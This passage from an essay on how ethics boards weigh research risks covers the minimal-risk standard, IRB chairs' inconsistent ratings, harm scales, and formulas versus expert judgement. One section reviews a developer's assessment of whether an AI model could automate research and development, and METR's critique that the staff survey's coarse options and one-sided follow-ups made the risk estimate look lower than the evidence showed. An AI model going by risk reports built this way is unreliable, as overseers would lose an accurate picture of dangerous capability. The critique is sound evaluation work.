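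It is unclear whether the biopsy that sometimes reveals a treatable condition should count as therapeutic. Wendler and Miller argue that if "therapeutic" means "may benefit the participant", nearly everything qualifies, since even research scans of healthy volunteers occasionally find a treatable brain tumour. Defining the term by the researchers' intentions doesn't help much, because they often intend both to help the patient and to answer the research question. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials*, a guideline for studies that randomize whole groups such as villages or clinics, recommends component analysis but broadens "therapeutic" to include any part of the experimental intervention, even an educational campaign.

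On this point the net risks test seems clearly better, because a board can estimate what a procedure may do to a patient without first deciding the procedure's purpose. Westra and de Beaufort (2011) argue in *The Merits of Procedure-Level Risk-Benefit Assessment* that the conventional approach isn't accurate enough to find all the net risks in a protocol, and that boards would do best to use the two newer methods together. This is sensible for finding risks, but a board that used both methods on the older drug would still have to choose between two verdicts.

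### When a package may be fair

In the slides, Wendler also raises a doubt about the rule against package deals. Some drugs can be given only through a central line, a tube into a large vein, which has its own risks. Nobody objects to letting the drug's benefit justify the line. Wendler asks whether a biopsy that researchers need to test a drug is much different.

Suppose patients cannot get the new liver drug outside the trial, and the trial would be worthless without the biopsies. The patient's choice is then between the standard drug and the new drug with a biopsy, and ten extra remissions for one bleed may be a good offer. Under Rajczi's test, a reviewer similarly considers the whole offer by asking whether informed people would agree to enter the study.

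Rid and Wendler (2011), in *A framework for risk-benefit evaluations in biomedical research*, expanded the net risks test to seven steps. They added an opening step, in which the board checks and improves the study's social value. In a later step, the board considers whether the benefits of other procedures justify a procedure's net risk. But researchers can describe almost any biopsy as necessary, so the board has to judge that claim carefully.

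### What counts as reasonable

Both methods end by comparing the remaining risk with the value of the knowledge, and neither gives a rule for doing so. In 2007, Paul Miller and Weijer criticized Franklin Miller's earlier work for leaving "reasonable" undefined. Franklin Miller had written that "there are no formulas available" and that the assessment called for careful, deliberated judgement. They replied that boards don't need a formula but do need standards that can supply public reasons. Without such standards, a board may use its discretion "as much through intuition as through reasoned reflection".

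This criticism is fair, and it also applies to Paul Miller and Weijer's own method. Clinical equipoise gives a board a standard for judging the drug but not the biopsy. In a footnote, they say that they are still working out how to specify the comparison between non-therapeutic risks and knowledge.

There is also no agreed upper limit on research risk for adults who can consent. Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, note that research regulations set no such limit, yet most review committees regard some risks as too high. Wendler and Miller had left the question open. They thought that allowing serious net risks would invite abuse, but that a complete ban would be hard to reconcile with letting adults become firefighters or soldiers.

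The US health department (HHS) reports that people have understood the FDA to expect component analysis in paediatric research. Risk to children in research is limited, but the limit uses undefined terms such as "minor increase over minimal risk", which HHS reports that people interpret and apply inconsistently.

### Bernabe's objection to both methods

Bernabe and colleagues think both methods go wrong earlier, by mixing together the four steps of analysis, evaluation, risk reduction (or "treatment") and decision. They observe that in Rid and Wendler's seven steps, the board starts by improving the study, which is treatment, before it has assessed anything. The board then lists the procedures, but has no step for setting out everything each procedure might do to a patient. They find the same mixture in component analysis, which considers clinical equipoise near the beginning, although they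 regard it as a matter for the final decision.

The order can matter, because a board that cuts risky procedures first could remove much of a study's value before considering it. In the liver trial, the board might protect patients by cancelling all 60 research biopsies and relying on the 40 routine ones. But patients who need a routine biopsy may be sicker than the rest, so their results alone might not show much about how the drug works in most people. Wendler's slides include a similar warning about cutting blood draws. Bernabe and colleagues add that members who call a risk unnecessary have already made an evaluation without stating it.

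They propose to divide the work:

- The sponsor analyses the risks and benefits, because it has the experts and the time.
- The board makes its own evaluation and compares it with the sponsor's or investigator's, to find out where they differ.
- The board examines the proposals for reducing risk and may suggest others.
- The board makes the final decision.

This would spare boards a task they can hardly complete in a meeting of a few hours, but it would also give the analysis to the party with the most to gain from approval. (The paper discloses that one of its four authors worked for the drug company GlaxoSmithKline and held its stock.) If the board then did its own evaluation, it would see where it and the sponsor weigh a bleed differently, but it might not discover a harm that the sponsor had left out. Two-thirds of Baugh's IRB chairs liked the idea of an outside group, which would avoid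 some of this conflict if somebody paid for it.

Rid and Wendler had already objected to the kind of scoring that Bernabe and colleagues favour for the evaluation, arguing that an algorithm allows only one verdict on each protocol. This objection matters less if the totals only guide the discussion, as Bernabe and colleagues intend. They also accept net risk and clinical equipoise as legitimate concerns, provided boards know which task each belongs to. So a board could divide its review into the tasks they propose and still assess the drug and the biopsy separately.

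## Estimating how likely and how serious the harms are

The hypothetical liver trial came with a figure for the chance that a biopsy would cause a serious bleed, but a real board has to find or guess that figure. Estimation is the step of a review where data can most directly replace intuition, because doctors have performed common procedures many thousands of times and some have counted the injuries. Boards don't always use these counts, and there may be none for a new drug or AI model.

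### The minimal-risk standard

American rules for research with children depend heavily on whether a risk is "minimal". Under the federal definition, a minimal risk involves harm or discomfort no more likely or severe than that "ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in routine physical or psychological examinations. If a study offers the children no prospect of direct benefit, an IRB may approve more than minimal risk only if the risk is a "minor increase" over minimal and the study is likely to produce knowledge about the children's own disorder. Any riskier study has to go to the federal health secretary, who consults experts and the public.

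The regulations don't list the risks of daily life or make clear whose life they mean. Wendler argues that they should mean the daily lives of average healthy children, even when the children in the study are ill. A child with leukaemia may have regular lumbar punctures, but on this reading an extra one for research still isn't a minimal risk. Otherwise researchers could expose sick children to more danger because their lives already contained more of it.

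*A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life* bases the standard on the risks that even a careful person runs by eating a meal or crossing the street. A defender still has to explain why these everyday risks should make a research risk acceptable. A child usually gets somewhere by crossing the street but may gain nothing from a research scan.

Even so, the comparison gives a board a reference point, and ethicists use it outside paediatrics too. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* describes a "consistency approach" to studies that deliberately infect volunteers. Reviewers compare a study's risks with those of permitted activities, such as walking and cooking, or with those of infection studies that boards have already accepted. Using earlier studies is convenient but somewhat circular, since one board's mistake could become the next board's benchmark.

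### How board chairs rated the same procedures

*How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004) examines how consistently boards use these categories. In 2002, Shah, Whittle and colleagues telephoned the chairs of 188 IRBs and asked them to classify procedures that researchers might carry out on healthy 11-year-olds purely for research. Most of the chairs had served on an IRB for at least six years. The table gives some of their answers. Rows add up to less than 100% because chairs could say they didn't know.

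| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase over minimal | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| Magnetic resonance scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Electromyography (recording the electrical activity of muscles) | 9% | 44% | 41% |
| One dose of a drug with a 1 in 100,000 chance of death and no other adverse effects | 7% | 30% | 59% |
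| Lumbar puncture without sedation | 2% | 16% | 78% |

The blood draw was the only procedure that most chairs considered minimal risk. Two-thirds put the allergy test in a category that an IRB can approve without benefit to the child, while 27% put it in the category that an IRB must refuse. One hospital's IRB could therefore approve a study using the test that another hospital's IRB would have to refuse.

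The chairs also disagreed about which benefits could lift that ban. Shah and colleagues found that 60% would count extra psychological counselling as a direct benefit, even if the research didn't need it. One in ten would count payment, although federal guidance is against it. A board that counts the counselling as a benefit could use it to justify an unrelated risky procedure, as in the package deal described earlier.

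Some of the disagreement probably came from missing data. For instance, the chairs may have had different ideas about how anxious a skin test makes a child, and nobody gave them a figure. But the question about the drug gave the probability of death, and they still split 37% to 59% on whether a board could approve it. They had no agreed way to tell whether that probability was large.

Shah and colleagues compared the drug with a car trip across town in rush hour, which they said carries about a 1 in 100,000 risk of death for a child. By that comparison, most of the chairs wanted to forbid a risk that families accept routinely. The result depends on the figure for the car trip, though. Rid, Emanuel and Wendler, in *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research* (2010), put the risk of death on "a riskier car trip" at about 0.2 per 100,000 for adolescents and adults, or 1 in 500,000. If that is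 closer to the truth for children, the drug is about five times as dangerous as the drive, and the chairs who rated it above minimal risk were right. Whether five times is a "minor" increase is another matter. (Wendler worked on both papers.)

Chairs aged 60 or over were more likely than those under 50 to put several procedures in a lower risk category. Chairs who said they relied heavily on the federal definition tended to rate some procedures as riskier, including the blood draw. Neither IRB experience nor profession predicted the answers to a statistically significant degree.

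This is better evidence of noise than the Dutch interviews, because everyone rated the same cases. It may still overstate how much whole boards differ, because the chairs answered alone, by telephone, and couldn't consult a colleague who knew about electromyography. A meeting might have moved some of them towards the middle, or the board might have adopted its most confident member's guess.

### A scale of harms

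Rid, Emanuel and Wendler offer a more systematic way to make the comparison with daily life. They worry that people who judge by intuition ignore the available data and tend to rate familiar activities as safer than unfamiliar ones. They also point out that an intuitive rating doesn't let anyone outside the board see why it called one procedure safe and another dangerous. Their method, the systematic evaluation of research risks, has four steps:

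1. List the harms that a procedure could cause.
2. Place each harm on a scale of seven levels of severity.
3. Estimate how likely each harm is, from data where possible.
4. Compare that likelihood with the likelihood of equally severe harms in an acceptable everyday activity.

If every likelihood is comparable with the everyday one, the procedure's risks don't exceed those of the activity.

The scale lets a board compare harms of different kinds. For example, basketball rarely causes liver inflammation, so to compare that harm with the risks of the sport, the board must decide which sports injury is about as bad. The scale runs from negligible harms, such as a bruise, through moderate ones, such as a simple fracture, to catastrophic ones, such as death or severe dementia. To place a harm, reviewers consider factors such as how painful it is, how long it lasts, what treatment it requires,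 whether it stops someone from working or having children, and how well people adapt to it.

Rid and colleagues began with five levels and ended with seven after consulting clinicians, ethicists and other experts, 43 of them in one round. They don't claim that seven is the correct number. They compare the choice to measuring temperature in Celsius, which has 100 degrees between zero and the boiling point of water, or in Fahrenheit, which has 212. They ask only that a scale make the necessary distinctions without becoming too hard to use.

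They tried the method on an allergy skin test and a needle biopsy of the liver, using published studies and expert opinion. The table shows their estimates per 100,000 people. It lists only some of the 18 harms they considered for the biopsy.

| Severity | Everyday comparison | Allergy skin test | Liver biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Bruise: about 100,000 | Brief pain: about 100,000 | Brief mild pain: about 100,000 |
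| Small | Common cold: about 22,000 | Mild allergic reaction: 11 to 30 | Anxiety: 31,000 |
| Moderate | Fracture or dislocation in a surfing contest: about 70 | Reaction that needs adrenaline: 2 to 5, including severe reactions | Bleed that needs a transfusion: 160 to 733 |
| Significant | Torn knee ligament in sports practice: about 8 | Reaction that needs a breathing tube: part of the 2 to 5 above | Bleed that needs surgery or a similar procedure: 67 |
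| Catastrophic | Death on a riskier car trip: about 0.2 | Death: about 0 (one case report) | Death: 0 to 40 |

The skin test's risks stay within those of everyday life at every level of harm, so Rid and colleagues class it as minimal risk. About 70% of the chairs Shah surveyed had rated it higher. The biopsy clearly exceeds minimal risk, even though its risk of death is very uncertain, because a bleed that needs surgery is about eight times as likely as a torn ligament at sports practice. The invented figure of 1 in 100 for the liver trial is a bit high for bleeding, since estimates for bleeding that needs a transfusion run from about 1 in 625 to 1 in 136.

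The method is much better than ticking a box for "minimal risk", because a critic can dispute a specific number that seems wrong. If two committees disagree, they can also see whether they differ over how bad a harm is or how often it happens. Only the second disagreement calls for more data.

Rid and colleagues also grade the evidence behind each estimate. More than 1,000 observations count as strong evidence, 100 to 1,000 as moderate and fewer than 100 as weak. They lower the grade if, for example, the methods were poor or the patients differed too much from the people in the new study. Expert opinion always counts as weak. When the evidence is weak, a committee can be more cautious.

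The everyday column, however, involves a good deal of choice. It combines a surfing contest, a sports practice, a car trip and a child's chance of having a cold on a given day. Few people's daily lives include all of these, and surfing is an unusual choice to represent ordinary life. The skin test also passes one comparison by a fairly small margin, with up to 5 serious reactions against 8 torn ligaments. If a committee chose a gentler sport with half as many torn ligaments, the skin test might no longer pass. Rid and colleagues accept that their method doesn't settle which activities are appropriate. They present driving and sports as a reasonable illustration, because people think it acceptable to ask someone to drive to a charity event or play in a charity game.

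Placing the harms on the scale also takes judgement. For these examples, small panels of physicians, a nurse and a philosopher rated each harm independently. They rarely disagreed, and when they did, it was usually by no more than one level. But one level can matter a lot, because the everyday figure drops from 70 for moderate harms to 8 for significant ones.

A board can also leave a harm out at the first step. Rid and colleagues list anxiety for the biopsy but not for the skin test, although Shah and colleagues had suggested anxiety as a reason for the chairs' disagreement. If anxiety counts as a small harm, as it does for the biopsy, the skin test would exceed the everyday figure if more than about 22 in 100 children felt anxious. The worked example concerns average healthy adults, so it doesn't really answer the question Shah and colleagues asked the chairs about 11-year-olds. The scale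 also has no examples of social or economic harm, because these depend too much on context. This makes it less useful for a survey of teenagers' sexual activity, where the main danger may be that a parent sees the answers.

All this would take far longer than an IRB usually has. Rid and colleagues cite a 1998 federal report that found some boards spending as little as eight minutes on a new protocol. They suggest that regional or national committees rate common procedures once and publish the results. Each IRB would then check only whether local conditions, such as an inexperienced clinic, called for a different rating. This seems sensible for blood draws and biopsies, but it helps less with a drug nobody has taken before. Rid and colleagues left it to later research to test whether trained committees could use the method, so their paper doesn't show that committees would agree more.

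### How much evidence is enough

Even a graded estimate doesn't settle how strong the evidence must be before a board approves a study, and the federal regulations don't set a standard. Resnik proposes that boards approve a study only if there is "clear and convincing" evidence that it satisfies every requirement. In American law, this standard falls between "more likely than not", which decides most civil cases, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Resnik would ask for even stronger evidence when a study exposes healthy volunteers to significant risks, because the volunteers get no medical benefit to offset those risks.

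Ellen Roche, 24, died in 2001 after joining a study at Johns Hopkins in which healthy volunteers inhaled hexamethonium, a drug that blocks certain nerve signals. *IRB Decision-Making with Imperfect Knowledge* uses the case to argue that a review board's decision depends on what information the board can get and how it interprets that information.

Smith and Anderson (2021), replying to Resnik in *Reimagining IRB Review to Incorporate a Clear and Convincing Standard of Evidence*, agree that meeting such a standard would be ideal and would make reviews more transparent. But they think the change is bigger than it looks and would in practice require a "novel system". Researchers would have to find and understand the relevant scientific and ethical evidence and include it in their proposals. Board members would have to discuss how much each piece of evidence matters before reaching a collective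 decision. Both groups would need training and time.

The legal comparison makes the shortage of time obvious. A jury can take days over one verdict, whereas many members of academic boards are volunteers with a pile of protocols to get through. Smith and Anderson note that independent boards, which pay their members, may have more time for each protocol, though still less than a jury. (They also disclose that they had discussed this research with Resnik, and that Smith had worked as Resnik's postdoctoral fellow.)

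The standard could cause trouble especially for early drug trials, because many of Baugh's chairs were dissatisfied with the animal and laboratory data. A strict board might have to refuse many of these trials, and a more lenient one might start calling weak evidence convincing.

A standard of evidence also can't settle every disagreement about risk. Shah's chairs could have had overwhelming evidence that a drug kills 1 person in 100,000 and still disagreed about whether that risk was acceptable for a child. Resnik doesn't expect data to settle such questions and leaves room for intuition and reflection. But with the standard, a board would at least have to notice when it was guessing.

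### When an AI developer's tests stop working

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) estimates a much less familiar risk. The company considered what might happen if AI models could carry out research and development by themselves. Very rapid progress might upset the balance of power between countries, or models with dangerous goals might use new technology against people. There is no count of past cases, and Anthropic's staff had not agreed on a probability.

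The assessors asked the narrower question of whether Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, could fully automate the work needed for R&D. They used AI research as an early proxy for other fields and compared the model with an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. They reasoned that if the model couldn't do that researcher's job, the wider risk was low for the time being.

Anthropic had automated tests for this, but they were largely too easy for Opus 4.6. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one in-house machine-learning set, so that set could no longer measure improvement. On another set, based on the company's own research, it scored 0.613. Anthropic had planned to rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher if a model scored below 0.6. This test therefore couldn't rule out that equivalence, but passing 0.6 doesn't show that the model can do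 an entry-level researcher's job. The threshold came from the test designer's judgement, so even the numerical part of the assessment was partly a matter of opinion.

The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to the software and tools around the model. Anthropic reported that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". Staff said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organization to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated R&D as "very low".

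Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the use of the survey when the model came out. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he complained that Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger with its planned methods and "went forward anyway". He still thought the release was justified, and considered other companies' systems worse.

### METR's review of the survey

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what advanced AI models can do, reviewed this part of the Risk Report and published its findings in May. Its reviewers, who saw the survey questions and other unpublished material, found serious weaknesses in the survey, including in its answer options.

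The lowest available answer to the most important question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen employees would all have chosen it whether they each thought the chance was 40% or one in a thousand, but only the second estimate would have given much support to a rating of "very low".

The answers weren't unanimous at first, either. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic messaged these five directly to clarify what they meant. The company concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It disclosed this in the system card, a document published with the model, but the Risk Report gave only the final result.

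It was reasonable to check whether people had understood the question, but Anthropic checked only the answers that implied more risk. If another employee had misread the question and chosen the low answer by mistake, the follow-up would have missed it, so checking could only lower the estimated risk. METR also thought employees might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. Its reviewers had no reason to think the pressure was strong here, although they saw only summaries of the exchanges, and they classed the problem as minor.

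One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but the Risk Report still said that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR's original review treated this as a significant fault. It would have been more accurate to say that one person gave no direct answer and the other fifteen, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%. METR dropped the criticism from its updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

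The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" the next level of risk under Anthropic's policy. The table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could encourage people to understate what the model could do.

Careful wording might not have been enough to make the answers reliable. METR's randomized trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had left it sceptical that people can judge such effects accurately. It especially doubted forecasts of what better tools might get out of a model that the respondents hadn't used for long. Anthropic's survey asked 16 people the same question and reported their answers in a table beside the test results, but each answer was still an employee's impression. The form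 didn't make those impressions more accurate, and some of the information they contained was lost because its scale was coarse.

The survey would count as weak evidence on the grading that Rid and colleagues use for medical risks, because it was expert opinion and had far fewer than 100 observations. A medical committee with such evidence would have reason to err on the side of caution. Anthropic had other evidence, including records of how quickly its models were improving, but it had low confidence in those.

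METR also found gaps in the argument connecting the survey to the conclusion. Anthropic hadn't shown that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, though METR thought this likely. A model could also be dangerous without completely replacing researchers. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously.

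Yet METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its reviewers relied on their own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of research after months of public use. They would probably have disagreed if they had seen only the evidence in the original Risk Report. Some of the evidence that persuaded them didn't exist when Anthropic released the model, so it supports the company's conclusion more than the company's method. Waiting to see whether anything goes wrong is also a poor way to test a model that might be dangerous.

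Anthropic's power to veto publication was a limitation of the review itself. METR described the terms as part of a pilot and hopes to change them. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything, and the published criticism is quite severe.

METR recommended that Anthropic add a survey answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or let people enter any percentage. It also recommended asking more people, using neutral wording, and reporting what access respondents had to the model and for how long. These changes would take little effort, and the finer scale would separate an employee who thinks 40% from one who thinks 1%. But they wouldn't make either employee a good forecaster, and people's intuitions about very small probabilities are unreliable.

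METR therefore also suggested measures that depend less on anyone's impression, such as how efficiently algorithms use computing power over time, or how much a company spends on the various inputs to AI research. Anthropic probably needs other evidence more now than it did then. According to Webull, in August 2026 the company rated the risk from automated R&D as low but was less confident in its assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

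## Combining risks and benefits by formula

After a board has estimated every risk and benefit of a study, it still has to combine the estimates into a decision, and most boards do this by discussion. The case for using a formula instead comes mainly from psychology, where researchers have compared experts with simple formulas for about seventy years. The experts have usually done no better than the formulas, and often worse.

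### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl popularised the comparison between a clinician's opinion and the result of an equation based on the same facts about a person. He reviewed twenty studies, on subjects including academic performance and parole violations. The equations consistently outperformed the skilled judges, according to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, and many clinical psychologists reacted with hostility.

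The dispute is only about how to combine the facts. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* points out that a formula can include subjective inputs, such as an interviewer's rating. A verdict backed by good reasons still counts as clinical judgement if the judge combined the facts in their head.

Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) covered 136 studies comparing mechanical and clinical prediction, and found the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. In a preface from the same year, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of studies favoured the clinician.

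In the full meta-analysis that Grove and colleagues published in 2000, the formulas' average advantage over experts was only about an eighth of a standard deviation (d = 0.12), which *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes as small but consistent. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which pooled 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods only somewhat more accurate. The typical result is therefore a tie or a modest win for the formula, and even a tie favours the formula because it costs almost nothing to run.

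The gaps are wider in hiring and university admissions. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and formulas predicted the same outcomes. With one possible exception, the experts had all the information the formulas used, and they often had more. The usual measure of success is the correlation between predictions and results, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. For job performance, the average correlation was 0.44 for formulas and 0.28 for experts who knew the jobs and the organizations. For students' grades, it was 0.58 for formulas and 0.48 for experts. On other academic measures, such as completing a degree, the two methods did almost equally well.

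Formulas did better in 24 of the 25 samples. In the other, faculty ratings of 38 students beat the formula by 0.74 to 0.54. However, a formula fitted to one group of people looks better on that group than it will on the next. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes but didn't reverse for any.

### Why crude weights work

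An ethics board has no data from which to calculate ideal weights for its formula. Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that this can matter much less than one would expect. An "improper" model adds up the relevant facts using weights not fitted to past results, such as equal or even randomly generated weights.

The table gives correlations from four of the comparisons Dawes reports. Researchers derived the fitted weights from past cases and then tested them on new ones.

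| Prediction | Human judges (average) | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

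Dawes and a colleague put the facts on a common scale and fixed the direction in which each one counted, so that a higher test score was always in a student's favour. They then generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each problem. On average, the resulting formulas still did better than the judges.

Equal weights beat fitted ones in three of the four rows. Dawes estimates that fitting needs at least 15 or 20 cases for every fact in the formula. There were 861 psychiatric patients for 11 test scores, so fitting was worthwhile, but only 90 Illinois students for 10 facts. The 0.19 for the Oregon admissions committee is less certain than the other figures because it comes from just 23 students. Kuncel and colleagues' pool includes some of the same data, so their results are not a fully independent check on those of Dawes.

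Dawes's explanation is that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated several features of each, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had virtually no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the doctors' ratings of the features did predict survival.

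Intuitive judgement goes wrong partly because people weigh the same facts differently from one case to the next. In an invented example, a doctor predicts how many days each of four patients will stay in hospital after surgery, using ratings from 0 to 10 for the patient's frailty and the difficulty of the operation. The doctor knows that both matter, but gives them different weights from patient to patient because one looks pale and another's operation brings to mind an easy case from last month. Averaging the two ratings by formula gives them equal weight for every patient.

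| Patient | Frailty | Difficulty | Doctor's weight on frailty | Doctor's forecast (days) | Formula's forecast (days) | Actual stay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 80% | 6.8 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 50% | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 20% | 4.2 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 50% | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The doctor's predictions are off by 1.4 days on average and the formula's by half a day. Patient C is frailer than patient A and had the harder operation, yet the doctor expects C to go home sooner. A formula with fixed weights would always predict a longer stay for C, even if the weights were somewhat wrong. A formula that always gave frailty 60% of the weight would be off by 0.85 days on average.

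The numbers in the table suit the formula, and a real doctor might have a good reason to treat patient C differently. But according to research summarized by Kuncel and colleagues, such insights add little or nothing to a formula's accuracy on average. Psychologists have also built formulas that imitate a particular judge, by finding the weights that best reproduce the judge's past predictions. These formulas usually predict better than the judge, as they did for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists in one study.

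### A challenge to the older evidence

Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the reviews behind the belief that structured tools are better than unaided judgement at predicting whether someone will commit an offence. Two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious methodological limitations. Many used legal or administrative decisions as a stand-in for unaided judgement.

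Their criticism was a good reason to repeat the comparison properly. Their preregistered follow-up meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, included only studies that compared the two methods directly. Across 31 studies and 45,673 judgements, total scores on the tools predicted offending significantly better. The main conclusion therefore held, at least for offending, but it applies only to unaided judgement. Formulas have no clear advantage over professionals who rate a set list of factors before deciding.

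### A verdict with no outcome to check

Researchers could check all of these predictions against what happened, such as a student's later grades or whether a prisoner on parole reoffended. When an IRB approves the spinal-fluid study, it may later learn how many volunteers had headaches, but it will never learn whether the findings justified the headaches. Since nobody can compare a board's verdicts with the true acceptability of the studies, the research on prediction can't show that a formula would weigh risks against benefits better than the board does.

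Some of the evidence still applies to a board's predictions. If a board expects one biopsy in a hundred to cause a bleed, a formula might well improve on that estimate. The evidence is harder to apply when the board has to decide whether one bleed in a hundred is too many.

Dawes had considered a similar difficulty in student admissions. Committees would ideally choose students who will flourish in their profession over the following decades, but nobody can measure that in time to fit a formula. He argued that a committee usually knows which facts count in an applicant's favour, so it should still add them up instead of relying on intuition. An ethics board has a further problem, because "acceptable risk" isn't an event that somebody could eventually observe, as a student's career is, so there is no outcome to fit a formula to.

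Dawes's closest example to a risk-benefit review is a dispute in Denver. In 1974 the police wanted a bullet that would more reliably stop an attacker from shooting back, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, then had ballistics experts rate the available bullets for stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each factor should count, so the psychologists weighted them equally. The highest-scoring bullet had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to injure people. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

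The mediation was impressive, but equal weighting probably explains only part of its success. The winning bullet was better than the old one in every respect, so any sensible weights would have favoured the change. The real choice was among the eight bullets that no alternative beat on both stopping power and harm, and there the weights mattered. The formula in effect counted harm twice and stopping power once, because the ratings for injury and for danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated.

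A formula can make decisions more consistent even when there is no outcome to check it against. In 1970 Dawes suggested that a fellowship committee at the University of Oregon use a points system to decide which departments would lose funding. The reply was that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it had realized that it could not defend cuts based on intuition.

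An IRB could gain in the same way. The chairs in Shah's survey disagreed about whether a board could approve an allergy skin test that had no benefit for the child. Under a shared rule, they would reach the same answer once they agreed on the inputs. A board could even use a formula that imitated its own past decisions, like the formulas that copied the clinical psychologists' judgements. That would remove much of the noise, but if the members had always overrated the risk of unfamiliar procedures, the formula would overrate it too. Defending one rule over another requires an ethical argument.

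### Steel's literal ratio

Steel (2026), in *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?*, offers such an argument. Robert Steel, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, observes that ethicists require a study's risks to be "proportionate" to its social value but have never explained what makes them so. He proposes to take the phrase "risk-benefit ratio" literally:

**Ratio = total expected harm to the participants' health ÷ total expected benefit to other people's health**

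To find each total, a reviewer multiplies the size of every effect by its probability and adds up the results for everyone concerned. The numerator of the ratio includes only net risk, and researchers must already have minimized the risks. If the ratio is 1 or less, the study passes this part of the review.

Steel's example is a proposal from early in the COVID-19 pandemic to infect healthy volunteers deliberately and so speed up the testing of vaccines. Critics thought these trials very unlikely to work in time, and concluded that their value couldn't justify the risk. Steel counts only deaths, for simplicity:

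- **Harm:** One estimate put a young, healthy volunteer's risk of death at 0.0025%. A study of this kind that later took place in England needed 36 volunteers. The expected number of deaths is 36 × 0.000025 = 0.0009.
- **Benefit:** About 15 million more people than usual died worldwide in the first two years of the pandemic, and 2% of that is 300,000. If the study had a 1 in 300 million chance of preventing those deaths, the expected number of lives saved is 300,000 ÷ 300,000,000 = 0.001.

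The ratio is 0.9, so the study passes. One in 300 million is roughly the chance of winning the US Powerball lottery, and Steel doubts that the critics meant to say even such a limited success was that unlikely.

A much stricter limit would make less difference than it seems. If a board required the benefits to be at least fifty times the risks (a ratio of 0.02 or less), a 1 in 30 million chance of preventing 10% of the deaths would be enough, because it gives 0.05 expected lives saved and a ratio of 0.018.

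Steel defends 1 as the limit by appealing to volunteers' freedom. He argues that if informed adults want to accept a modest risk so that others can gain more than the volunteers lose, a board that stops them overrides their choice and makes the overall result worse. He would not go above 1, partly because very few people want to join a study that does more harm than good. Rajczi would let those few take part. Steel also wants researchers to tell volunteers how little a study is likely to achieve, and some might lose interest when they hear this.

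Steel also thinks a board should compare the ratio with a fixed number, not with the ratios of other studies. Someone whose mother had dementia may prefer to volunteer for dementia research, even if a heart study would do more good for the same risk. A board that rejected the dementia study also couldn't transfer the study's funding to the heart study. Funders can, so Steel leaves such comparisons mostly to them.

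This defence of the ratio depends on consent, and Steel intends it for research on competent adults, so it doesn't apply to an AI developer's decision to release a model.

### Two objections to the ratio

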